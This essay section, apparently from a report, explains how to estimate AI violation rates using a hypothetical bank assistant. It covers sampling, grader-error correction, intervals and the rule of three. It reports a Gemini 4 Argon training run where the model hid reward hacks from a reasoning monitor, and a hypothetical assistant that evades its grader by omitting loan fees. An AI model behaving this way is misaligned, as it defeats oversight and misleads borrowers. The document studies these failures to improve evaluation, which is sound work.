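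In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, a group that includes May and Google DeepMind researchers, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. One of their concerns is a problem they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Models have also absorbed most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma may be little more than recall.

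Models can also be brittle, meaning that small changes in a question's form can change their answers. According to UAB Reporter, the paper cites a case in which models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or pick from multiple choices. Haas and colleagues recommend asking unfamiliar questions designed to expose imitation, repeating them in different wordings and formats, and testing for positive signs of competence. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

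Defenders of the conduct view rightly answer that all these tests still examine conduct, since the testers change a detail and watch what the model writes. Both sides can therefore accept behaviour as evidence. They disagree about whether behaviour in recorded traffic is enough, or whether the operator also needs to know what the system would do in cases that have not come up.

Two versions of the bank's assistant might ask further questions for different reasons. One does so whenever a transfer might harm the person who owns the money, the other whenever the word "elderly" appears. If every suspicious request last month happened to contain that word, the two versions would have identical records. But only the first would ask further questions when a son wants to move "Mum's savings" and doesn't mention her age. The bank couldn't have learned which version it had from last month's violation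 rate, but it would have found out by testing the assistant on a few dozen invented requests with the wording changed.

How much this matters depends on the system's job. If an assistant only explains the bank's products, and next month's questions will resemble last month's, a good record of conduct may be enough. An agent that moves money on its own will meet situations that nobody foresaw, and its record is a much weaker guide to how it will behave in them. Lazar notes that an operator can reduce the need for moral judgement by limiting what a system can do or where it works, but that this makes the system somewhat less useful.

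Researchers also disagree about how well current models reason about moral dilemmas. *MoReBench* (2025) tested this with criteria that philosophers wrote for each case, and the models' answers met only about 60% to 75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks, since the philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider while the models wrote a free-form answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 of the cases, the models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, whereas their free-form answers had scored 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were less general than the benchmark requires, and rewriting these raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

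This is strong evidence that models know what matters in a written case, but weaker evidence of moral competence as a whole. Four much smaller models captured 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' points, so the task may be too easy to separate good reasoners from mediocre ones. Models can also list a consideration without acting on it. In *Blind Refusal*, models discussed what was wrong with a rule and then enforced it anyway.

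*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A bank can leave open whether moral competence requires these things, because a competence claim in the sense used here does not depend on the answer.

### Whose standard defines a violation

Every violation rate depends on someone's view of what counts as wrong, and reasonable people differ. Suppose a customer who often pays a betting site asks a bank's assistant for a higher credit limit. A debt charity might call it a violation if the assistant didn't mention the bank's gambling block, but the customer might feel insulted if the bank commented on a lawful hobby. More data would not settle this, nor does professional training, since even clinicians disagreed over which ChatGPT replies were acceptable.

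The bank can measure how much the disagreement matters, for example by giving the same 1,000 conversations about credit to two panels, one from its compliance department and one from the charity. Suppose the compliance panel flags five, the charity's panel flags 30, and four are on both lists. Then 0.4% of the conversations break both standards and 3.1% break at least one. Readers would learn far more from that range, published with the panels' names and instructions, than from the compliance department's rate of 0.5% alone.

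Lazar takes a similar approach to moral reasoning in general. Lazar's group judges whether a model's answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range that society accepts, rather than whether it matches a supposedly correct verdict. The approach draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens of a free society will disagree about deep moral questions. Somebody still has to decide where the accepted range ends, so the bank would have to say who made that decision.

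Lazar names three other properties that evaluators can measure without agreeing on the verdict. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. Robustness means giving the same answer when only something morally irrelevant changes, such as the customer's spelling. Coherence means giving answers to different cases that make sense together.

Lazar's group tested coherence with what it calls ladders. Each ladder has seven statements that differ only in the amount of something that matters, so each is a better choice than the one before. A model chose repeatedly between each statement on the ladder and an unrelated one. If its preferences are coherent, it should pick the ladder statement more often as the amount rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, scored 10%.

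The bank could test the assistant on versions of a suspected scam in which a customer is about to send a stranger £50, £500 or £5,000. People will disagree about the sum at which the assistant should interrupt the payment, but almost nobody would defend an assistant that warned the customer about £50 and stayed silent about £5,000. Such tests can expose arbitrary treatment, but the bank still needs a defensible standard, because an assistant that was indifferent to every victim would also be consistent.

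The problem is larger for systems used around the world, because norms vary between cultures as well as between panels. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global initiative to develop culturally specific tests may be the answer. Until such tests exist, a bank with customers in several countries should at least avoid presenting its head office's standard as one that all its customers share.

### When the metric becomes a target

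The violation rate is harder to interpret once people use it to improve the assistant rather than just to record what it does. Managers may get bonuses for lowering it, or engineers may train the model to avoid replies that the grader flags. In either case, the rate can fall because the behaviour improves or because violations move to cases the grader does not check. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

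Google published an unusually clear example in October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. The example involves reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model lost reward for writing about a shortcut.

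Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

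As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacks, to 126. The hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words a 61% improvement, even though the total number of hacks had risen.

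The run was small and contributed to no production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini as people use it. In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first run. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

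The same thing could happen at the bank without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train the assistant against the grader for loan costs, and the grader only checks conversations in which the assistant says it "recommends" a loan. The assistant may learn to write instead that many customers in the same position choose the Flexi Loan, and to leave out the fees. The violation rate would fall towards zero, but borrowers would be as badly informed as before.

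The bank can guard against this by keeping at least one measure out of the training process. For example, compliance staff could read a monthly sample of conversations that mention a loan, without ever showing the engineers their individual verdicts. The bank could also check whether people who took out loans after a chat later complained about unexpected fees. If the violation rate falls and these figures do not, the assistant has probably learned to satisfy the grader.

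A falling violation rate is often real progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The strength of such evidence depends on whether the evaluators looked for cheating in the finished work or relied on what the model wrote about it, and on whether the developer had trained the model against the same check.

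## Estimating a violation rate from production traffic

The bank's 0.02% is the share of sampled conversations that its grader flagged, but the bank is making a claim about the share of all 2 million conversations that contain violations. To estimate that share, the bank has to define the traffic, draw a sample, grade it, check the grades against human judgments, correct for the grader's mistakes, report an interval, and watch for drift from month to month. Violations are so rare here that a small error in one of these steps can be larger than the violation rate.

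### Which traffic counts

A violation rate describes only the conversations that could have entered the sample, and published studies often leave some out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so its figures don't describe business accounts. For one study, Anthropic drew 4,459,238 Claude.ai conversations from April 2025, but only from the Free and Pro plans, and it excluded content-creation tasks.

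Such exclusions can be sensible, but they can bias the estimate if the assistant behaves differently in the excluded traffic. Suppose the bank's grader can't read some of the languages that the app supports, so the bank leaves out 10% of conversations. If prevalence is 0.025% in the rest but ten times as high in the excluded conversations, the overall figure is 0.0475%, nearly double. The bank couldn't detect this from its sample. Its claim covers every supported language, so the bank would have to find graders who can read the excluded conversations or narrow the claim.

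### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every conversation in the month has the same chance of selection. This method is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but inefficient when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.025%, a sample of 50,000 conversations contains only 12.5 violations on average.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more efficient method that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. The system first gives each item a weight, roughly its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. Items with higher weights are more likely to be picked, but a small constant gives even the safest-looking items some chance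 of selection. An AI grader then judges the picked items against the written policy, without using the risk score. The system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much.

The bank could do something similar with two risk groups. Suppose a lightweight classifier picks out 40,000 conversations a month that probably contain a loan recommendation, and the bank samples 25,000 from these and 25,000 from all the others. Suppose also that 500 violations occur each month, 20 of them in conversations the classifier missed, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

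| Group | Conversations | Sampled | Each one stands for | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable loan recommendation | 40,000 | 25,000 | 1.6 | About 300 | 480 |
| All others | 1,960,000 | 25,000 | 78.4 | Usually 0, sometimes 1 | 0 or 78 |

Without reweighting, the bank would report 300 violations in 50,000 conversations, or 0.6%, which is 24 times the true rate. With reweighting, it would usually estimate 480 violations a month. About one month in four, the sample would include a violation from the second group and the estimate would rise to 558, so the estimates would average the true 500 over many months. They would vary about a third as much as estimates from a simple random sample of the same size.

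At Pinterest, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data. When they made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates became up to 63% less precise but stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. Relying too heavily on the scores reduced precision more. Raising them to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

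Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can rerun the simulation but can't check the results. The company measures posts rather than AI replies, but its sampling method should work for replies too, since it requires only a complete list of items and a rough risk score for each.

### Grading the sample and checking the grader

The grader needs a written rule and the whole conversation. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In one of the study's scenarios, a customer with dairy in the basket mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's final reply may look fine on its own, and the grader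 can see the danger only by comparing it with the earlier messages.

The main problem, however, was that the check that decided whether a conversation passed never used the AI grader's notes. The grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. The conversations came from a test generator that favoured difficult cases, so the check would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic, but ignoring the notes would be just as serious a fault there. The bank can look for such faults by inserting a few known violations into the logs and checking whether they appear in the published count.

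Next, the bank must measure how often its grader is wrong by having people judge some of the same conversations. Overall agreement between people and the grader is a poor guide when violations are rare, because a grader that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 99.975% of the bank's conversations. Anthropic's April 2025 study required more than 80% agreement between people and its AI grader. That may be reasonable for common topics, but a grader could meet that threshold and still wrongly flag several conversations in every hundred. The bank needs separate figures for recall, the share of real violations the grader catches, and the false positive rate, the share of acceptable conversations it wrongly flags.

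Human judgements contain errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but only eight of the 16 conversations that either person marked as defective were marked by both. For this reason, Pinterest checks its grader against the majority verdict of three people. Dobi and colleagues report that the majority verdict was measurably more accurate than a single reviewer's.

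The conversations used to check the grader should come from the same sample as the estimate. If the bank measured recall on violations that customers had complained about, it would mostly be testing obvious violations and would overestimate the grader's recall. False positives also tend to cluster in particular kinds of conversation. When OpenAI investigated a low score for hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5, it traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policy permits such translations. The bank's grader could make a similar mistake whenever a customer pastes in another lender's advertisement and asks for a summary.

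### Correcting for the grader's errors

A flag can arise in two ways. Either the conversation contains a violation and the grader catches it, or the conversation is acceptable and the grader flags it by mistake. Adding the two gives

measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The right-hand side can be regrouped as the false positive rate plus prevalence × (recall − false positive rate). Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives

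prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI graders.

Dobi and colleagues use the first equation to show why false positives matter so much when violations are rare. If 0.1% of a million views, or 1,000, went to violating content, a grader with a recall of 0.9 would flag 900 of them. If its false positive rate were also 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 999 of the other 999,000 views. More than half of the flags would then be false, and the measured rate would be 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Low recall has a more limited effect, since missing half the violations would at worst halve the measured rate, while false positives can inflate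 it with no comparable limit.

Suppose the bank's grader has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.005%. The ten flags in 50,000 conversations give a measured rate of 0.02%, so

prevalence = (0.0002 − 0.00005) ÷ (0.60 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.00025, or 0.025%

The same calculation is easier to follow in numbers of conversations. The grader would wrongly flag about 2.5 of the 50,000, which leaves 7.5 real violations among the ten flags. These are 60% of the violations in the sample, so the total is about 12.5. Over 2 million conversations, that is 500 violations a month, rather than the 400 calculated from the raw rate.

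When recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, the correction divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. The same paper notes that reusing a grader's error rates for a different model assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on both. The bank therefore shouldn't apply error rates from version 4.0 of its assistant to version 4.1 without checking them again. The correction also fails if a grader flags nothing. For Zhang and colleagues' batch, which had 23 confirmed defects, it would give a prevalence of zero or less.

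### The false positive rate that would explain everything

The bank's result depends on a false positive rate so small that it is hard to measure. If the true rate were 0.02% instead of 0.005%, the grader would wrongly flag about ten conversations in 50,000. That would account for every flag, so the corrected prevalence would be zero.

To rule this out with a separate set of checked conversations, the bank would need people to confirm about 15,000 as clean, and the grader would have to flag none of them. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.02% would have only a 5% chance of flagging none. But even a grader as good as the bank hopes, with a rate of 0.005%, would wrongly flag at least one of the 15,000 about half the time, and the bank would then have to check thousands more.

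For the sample it already has, the bank could ask two compliance officers to read the ten flagged conversations, mixed with unflagged ones so that the officers don't know which the grader picked. If they confirm seven or eight, the other two or three are false flags, and the bank doesn't need to estimate the false positive rate first.

Recall is harder to estimate. About five violations would remain among the 49,990 conversations the grader passed, so a person reading those at random would find about one in every 10,000. The bank could look first at conversations with high risk scores and reweight the results, as Pinterest does. It could also write artificial violations and count how many the grader catches, but that measures recall only for the kinds of violation its staff thought of.

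*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing the interval by adapting the mix of human-checked examples to the grader. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues base the size of their checks mainly on how many clean items they need to estimate a small false positive rate precisely.

### Reporting an interval

Another random sample from the same month might have produced six flags or fifteen instead of ten. The standard 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 4.8 to 18.4. Applying the correction to both ends gives a prevalence between about 0.008% and 0.053%, or between 150 and 1,060 violations a month. Even the upper end is below the bank's limit of one in a thousand conversations. But the assistant recommends a loan in only 2% of conversations, and the interval for the violation rate among those is about 0.4% to 2.6%, which is entirely above one in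 a thousand.

These intervals treat the grader's error rates as known exactly, although the bank has to estimate them too. Suppose the grader caught 60 of 100 known violations and wrongly flagged one of 20,000 clean conversations. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for combining the uncertainties:

variance of prevalence ≈ [variance of measured rate + prevalence² × variance of recall + (1 − prevalence)² × variance of false positive rate] ÷ (recall − false positive rate)²

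With the bank's numbers, about 60% of the variance comes from sampling conversations, 38% from uncertainty about the false positive rate and 2% from uncertainty about recall. The interval is roughly 30% wider than it would be with sampling error alone. Its lower end falls to zero because one false flag in 20,000 clean conversations is also compatible with a false positive rate above 0.02%. Checking another 20,000 clean conversations would therefore improve the bank's estimate far more than finding another 100 violations to test recall on.

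The formula is only approximate for counts as small as these, and simulation is usually safer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, uses a method the bank could copy. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer redraws the sample at random from the data, redraws the grader's error rates within their uncertainty, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The study redraws whole papers rather than single reviews, because reviews of the same paper resemble each other. The bank should likewise redraw whole customers, since someone who asks about loans five times may get the same incomplete answer each time.

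### Watching for drift

A change in the measured rate can come from the assistant, the customers, the rule, the grader or chance. If the bank's count rose from 10 flags in November to 15 in December, random sampling could easily account for the difference. The count would have to more than double before the bank could be reasonably confident of a real change. Pinterest grades between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy in its examples, and its weighted samples let it detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

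Replacing the grader can change the measured rate even when the assistant behaves exactly as before. Dobi and colleagues compared several AI models as graders with a single human reviewer. For one policy, the models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the human's to four points above. If the bank switched to a grader with a recall of 0.78 and the same false positive rate, it would expect about 12 flags instead of ten. Pinterest fixes the version of its grading model where it can, records every version of its policies and instructions, and periodically regrades old samples to keep the figures comparable.

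Definitions change as well. In its safety tests for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories because they overlapped. The change removes double counting, but readers can't treat a difference between the new "hate" score and an old one as progress. The bank would have the same problem if it moved hidden fees from its loan rule to a new rule on clear language. It could solve this by grading one month's sample under both versions and publishing both results.

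Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises in the estimated violation rate as suspect until they have regraded the same items and sent the most influential flags to experts, because grading errors tend to push the estimate up when violations are rare. But an operator that investigates every rise and accepts every fall will end up with a record that looks too good. Someone checking an ethical claim should ask whether the operator examined months with low rates as closely as months with high ones.

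### OpenAI's mental-health figures

A violation rate can be hard to recover from published numbers, as OpenAI's October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations in ChatGPT show. They cover three quantities that are easy to confuse: how many users show signs of distress, how much ChatGPT's replies improved in production traffic, and how well the model scores on deliberately difficult tests.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Change in non-compliant replies in production | Compliance on hard tests, new model against old |
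|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 0.07% | Down 65% | 92% against 27% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | Down 65% | 91% against 77% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | Down about 80% | 97% against 50% |

**User prevalence.** The percentages of weekly users are small, but they represent many people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some people twice.

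OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It published neither its recall nor its false positive rate, so outsiders can't correct its figures for missed cases and false positives. The correction could be large. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of unaffected users and caught half of the affected ones, a measured rate of 0.15% would mean a true rate of 0.2%. If it caught 90% of them, with the same false positive rate, the true rate would be 0.11%.

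The falls of 65% to 80% in non-compliant replies are relative. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% of replies in these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. The German technology site Heise, in *ChatGPT*, took the figures to mean that more than 20% of replies still fell short, which treats the share of failures that remained as a share of all replies. Dataconomy (2025) reported that desirable replies had become about 65% more frequent, which doesn't follow either. If 90% of replies had been compliant before, a 65% cut in failures would raise that to 96.5%, an increase of only about 7%.

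The rise in test scores from 27% to 92% comes from more than 1,000 challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores as 0.273 and 0.926 and states that AI models did the grading. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Part of the gain may come from this choice of cases. A model will score low on conversations chosen because it failed them, and a different model will tend to do better on them even if it is no better overall.

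Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies to serious mental-health situations and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI grader. But GPT-4o is an older model, whereas the production figures and automated tests compared the new model with the GPT-5 version released that August.

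The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians clearly shared some standard, but they still differed on about one reply in four. A compliance score of 92% measures compliance with guidelines that OpenAI wrote and had outside experts review. Because clinicians differ in their judgments, any given clinician might approve a different share of the replies.

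The figures are fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved, since the results from production traffic, automated tests and clinicians agree. To judge whether the replies are now good enough, readers would still need the unpublished production rate, with an interval and the grader's error rates.

### Newer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI released the October 2025 figures, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year showing whether the harms had become less common. Two later OpenAI posts did not include that data. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and announced new tests, but gave no new rates. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that safe replies in long conversations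 had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These are relative gains on internal tests designed to be hard. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

OpenAI's documentation for individual models comes closer to providing such a rate. For GPT-5.5, the company estimated how often the model produced disallowed content on anonymised conversations chosen to resemble production traffic. It made this estimate before release, so the figure is a forecast rather than a measurement of use. Its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant ran without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the results describe the model rather than the whole system that people use.

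In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that less than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, adds that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but testing that requires a comparison with similar teenagers who saw no reminder, because some of them would also have stopped.

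None of these figures is a violation rate. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably finished before the parental controls became active, while Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The tests used just over a dozen accounts, so they can reveal a fault but not how often it affects real families. OpenAI could show this by publishing the share of alerts that reached parents on time.

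Anthropic's published test scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on suicide and self-harm vary with the test used. The model responded appropriately to 98.7% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 78% of longer conversations. When Anthropic had it continue real conversations that older models had already handled badly, the figure was 73%. None of these scores is a rate in production traffic.

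*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a published violation rate. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of the conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief or presented invented information as fact. In 0.048%, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Unlike OpenAI's production figures, these are absolute rates with a stated sample, period and interval, and the researchers published the instructions they gave the grader.

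The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they cover only sampling error. Before the main grading, a smaller model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and this step kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of any problem under study. If it lost a tenth of the severe reality-distortion cases, the true rate would be about 0.084%, which is outside the sampling-error range around 0.076%. The check on the main grader was lenient. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a grader could achieve that while regularly confusing "moderate" with "severe".

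The rates also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. The overall rate would therefore fall if many more programmers started using Claude.

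## What few or no recorded violations can prove

The grader found no severe violations, such as the assistant showing a customer's balance to a stranger, in the bank's 50,000 conversations. A clean sample puts an upper limit on how often severe violations happen, but it can't prove that they never do.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of all conversations contain a severe violation, and that the bank draws n conversations independently and at random. Each one is free of severe violations with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

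(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For the bank, 3 ÷ 50,000 is 0.006%, or 120 severe violations a month among 2 million conversations. The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't rule out 120. If the true number were 20 a month, the bank would still get a clean sample about 61% of the time.

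A grader that misses violations weakens the bound. If its recall is 60%, the bank has to divide the bound by 0.6, which raises it to 0.01%, or 200 violations a month.

The rule also helps interpret counts of zero that other people publish. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, never misgraded in 2,800 test runs. That result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to 0.11%, or about one run in 930.

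A few recorded violations raise the limit, but by less than one might expect. These bounds for the bank's sample assume perfect recall:

| Severe violations in 50,000 conversations | Best estimate per month | 95% upper bound per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 1 | 40 | 190 |
| 2 | 80 | 252 |
| 5 | 200 | 421 |
| 10 | 400 | 678 |

The bounds come from the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. The bell curve does not, because its usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when the count is zero. Any sample with no violations would then seem to prove that the true rate is zero. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several well-known driverless-car estimates for relying on the bell curve when crash numbers are low.

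### Sample sizes for rare harms

The bank can also turn the rule around and ask how many clean conversations it would need to support a given claim.

| Claim about severe violations | Clean conversations needed, perfect grader | With a recall of 60% | Time to collect the larger number if the bank grades everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a month | 60,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 days |
| Fewer than 10 a month | 600,000 | 1 million | 15 days |
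| Fewer than 1 a month | 6 million | 10 million | 5 months |
| Fewer than 1 a year | 72 million | 120 million | 5 years |

If one severe violation occurred, the bank would need about 9.5 million conversations instead of 6 million. It would also need people to check the grader's false alarms. If the grader wrongly reported severe violations in 0.005% of the 10 million conversations, they would have about 500 to read.

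If the bank graded every conversation with a perfect grader, it would know exactly how many severe violations occurred in those months. It would need the rule of three only to put an upper limit on the rate of severe violations in later months, and the limit would be valid only if those months resembled the graded ones.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes independent observations, and conversations with the same customer may not be independent. A simple random sample of conversations avoids this problem for the month it came from. If the bank instead picks 12,500 customers and reads all four of each customer's conversations, the problem can return. For instance, if the assistant fails everyone with a joint account every time and nobody else, the second, third and fourth conversations provide no new information. The bank then has 12,500 independent observations rather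 than 50,000, and its upper bound rises from 120 affected conversations a month to 480.

Violations that share a cause are a bigger problem for predictions. One wrong database entry could produce hundreds of severe violations in an afternoon. For this kind of fault, a clean month is one observation, not 2 million, and even 12 clean months are compatible with the fault occurring in more than one month in five. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that independence is easiest to justify when a system effectively resets between tasks. The assumption fails in long conversations and in agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

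Traffic also changes, and small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a violation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. One model, Phi-4, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of answering one rewording of it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small set of school mathematics problems caused failures at disproportionately high rates. If customers start sending more inputs that cause failures, a bound based on last month's traffic no longer holds.

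Each time the bank updates the assistant, it has to start collecting evidence again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. If the bank releases a new version every two months, no version will handle the 6 million conversations needed to support the claim of fewer than one severe violation a month. The bank could pool the data from its versions, as Waymo does with its software releases, but it would have to assume that no version was much worse than the others.

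Sampling repeatedly makes it more likely that at least one sample will contain no severe violations by luck. If the true number is 120 severe violations a month, a sample of 50,000 has a 5% chance of being clean. If the bank draws a new sample every month for a year, it has a 46% chance of getting at least one clean sample, and it could advertise that one alone. The bank can prevent this by fixing the sample size in advance and reporting all the months together.

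Finally, the grader's recall is zero for any harm that its rules leave out, such as encouraging a customer's gambling. Calculating an upper bound requires dividing by recall, so the bank can't set one on how often these harms occur, however many conversations it reviews.

### Older results on the limits of testing

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), written at NASA, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure, and a reliable estimate would require several.

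Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could shorten the process by fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

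Systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 16 days for a system that gets one input a month if each test takes a tenth of a second. A chat assistant partly fits this exception because it can answer test questions around the clock on many machines. But the test questions have to resemble real ones, and someone has to judge the answers. Butler and Finelli warn that judging often takes much longer than running the test.

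*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that developers would have to test driverless cars for hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains the report's best-known result. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

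Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered close to the 275 million miles, but that took years of operation. An operator in this position has to either release the system before collecting that evidence or find another kind of evidence.

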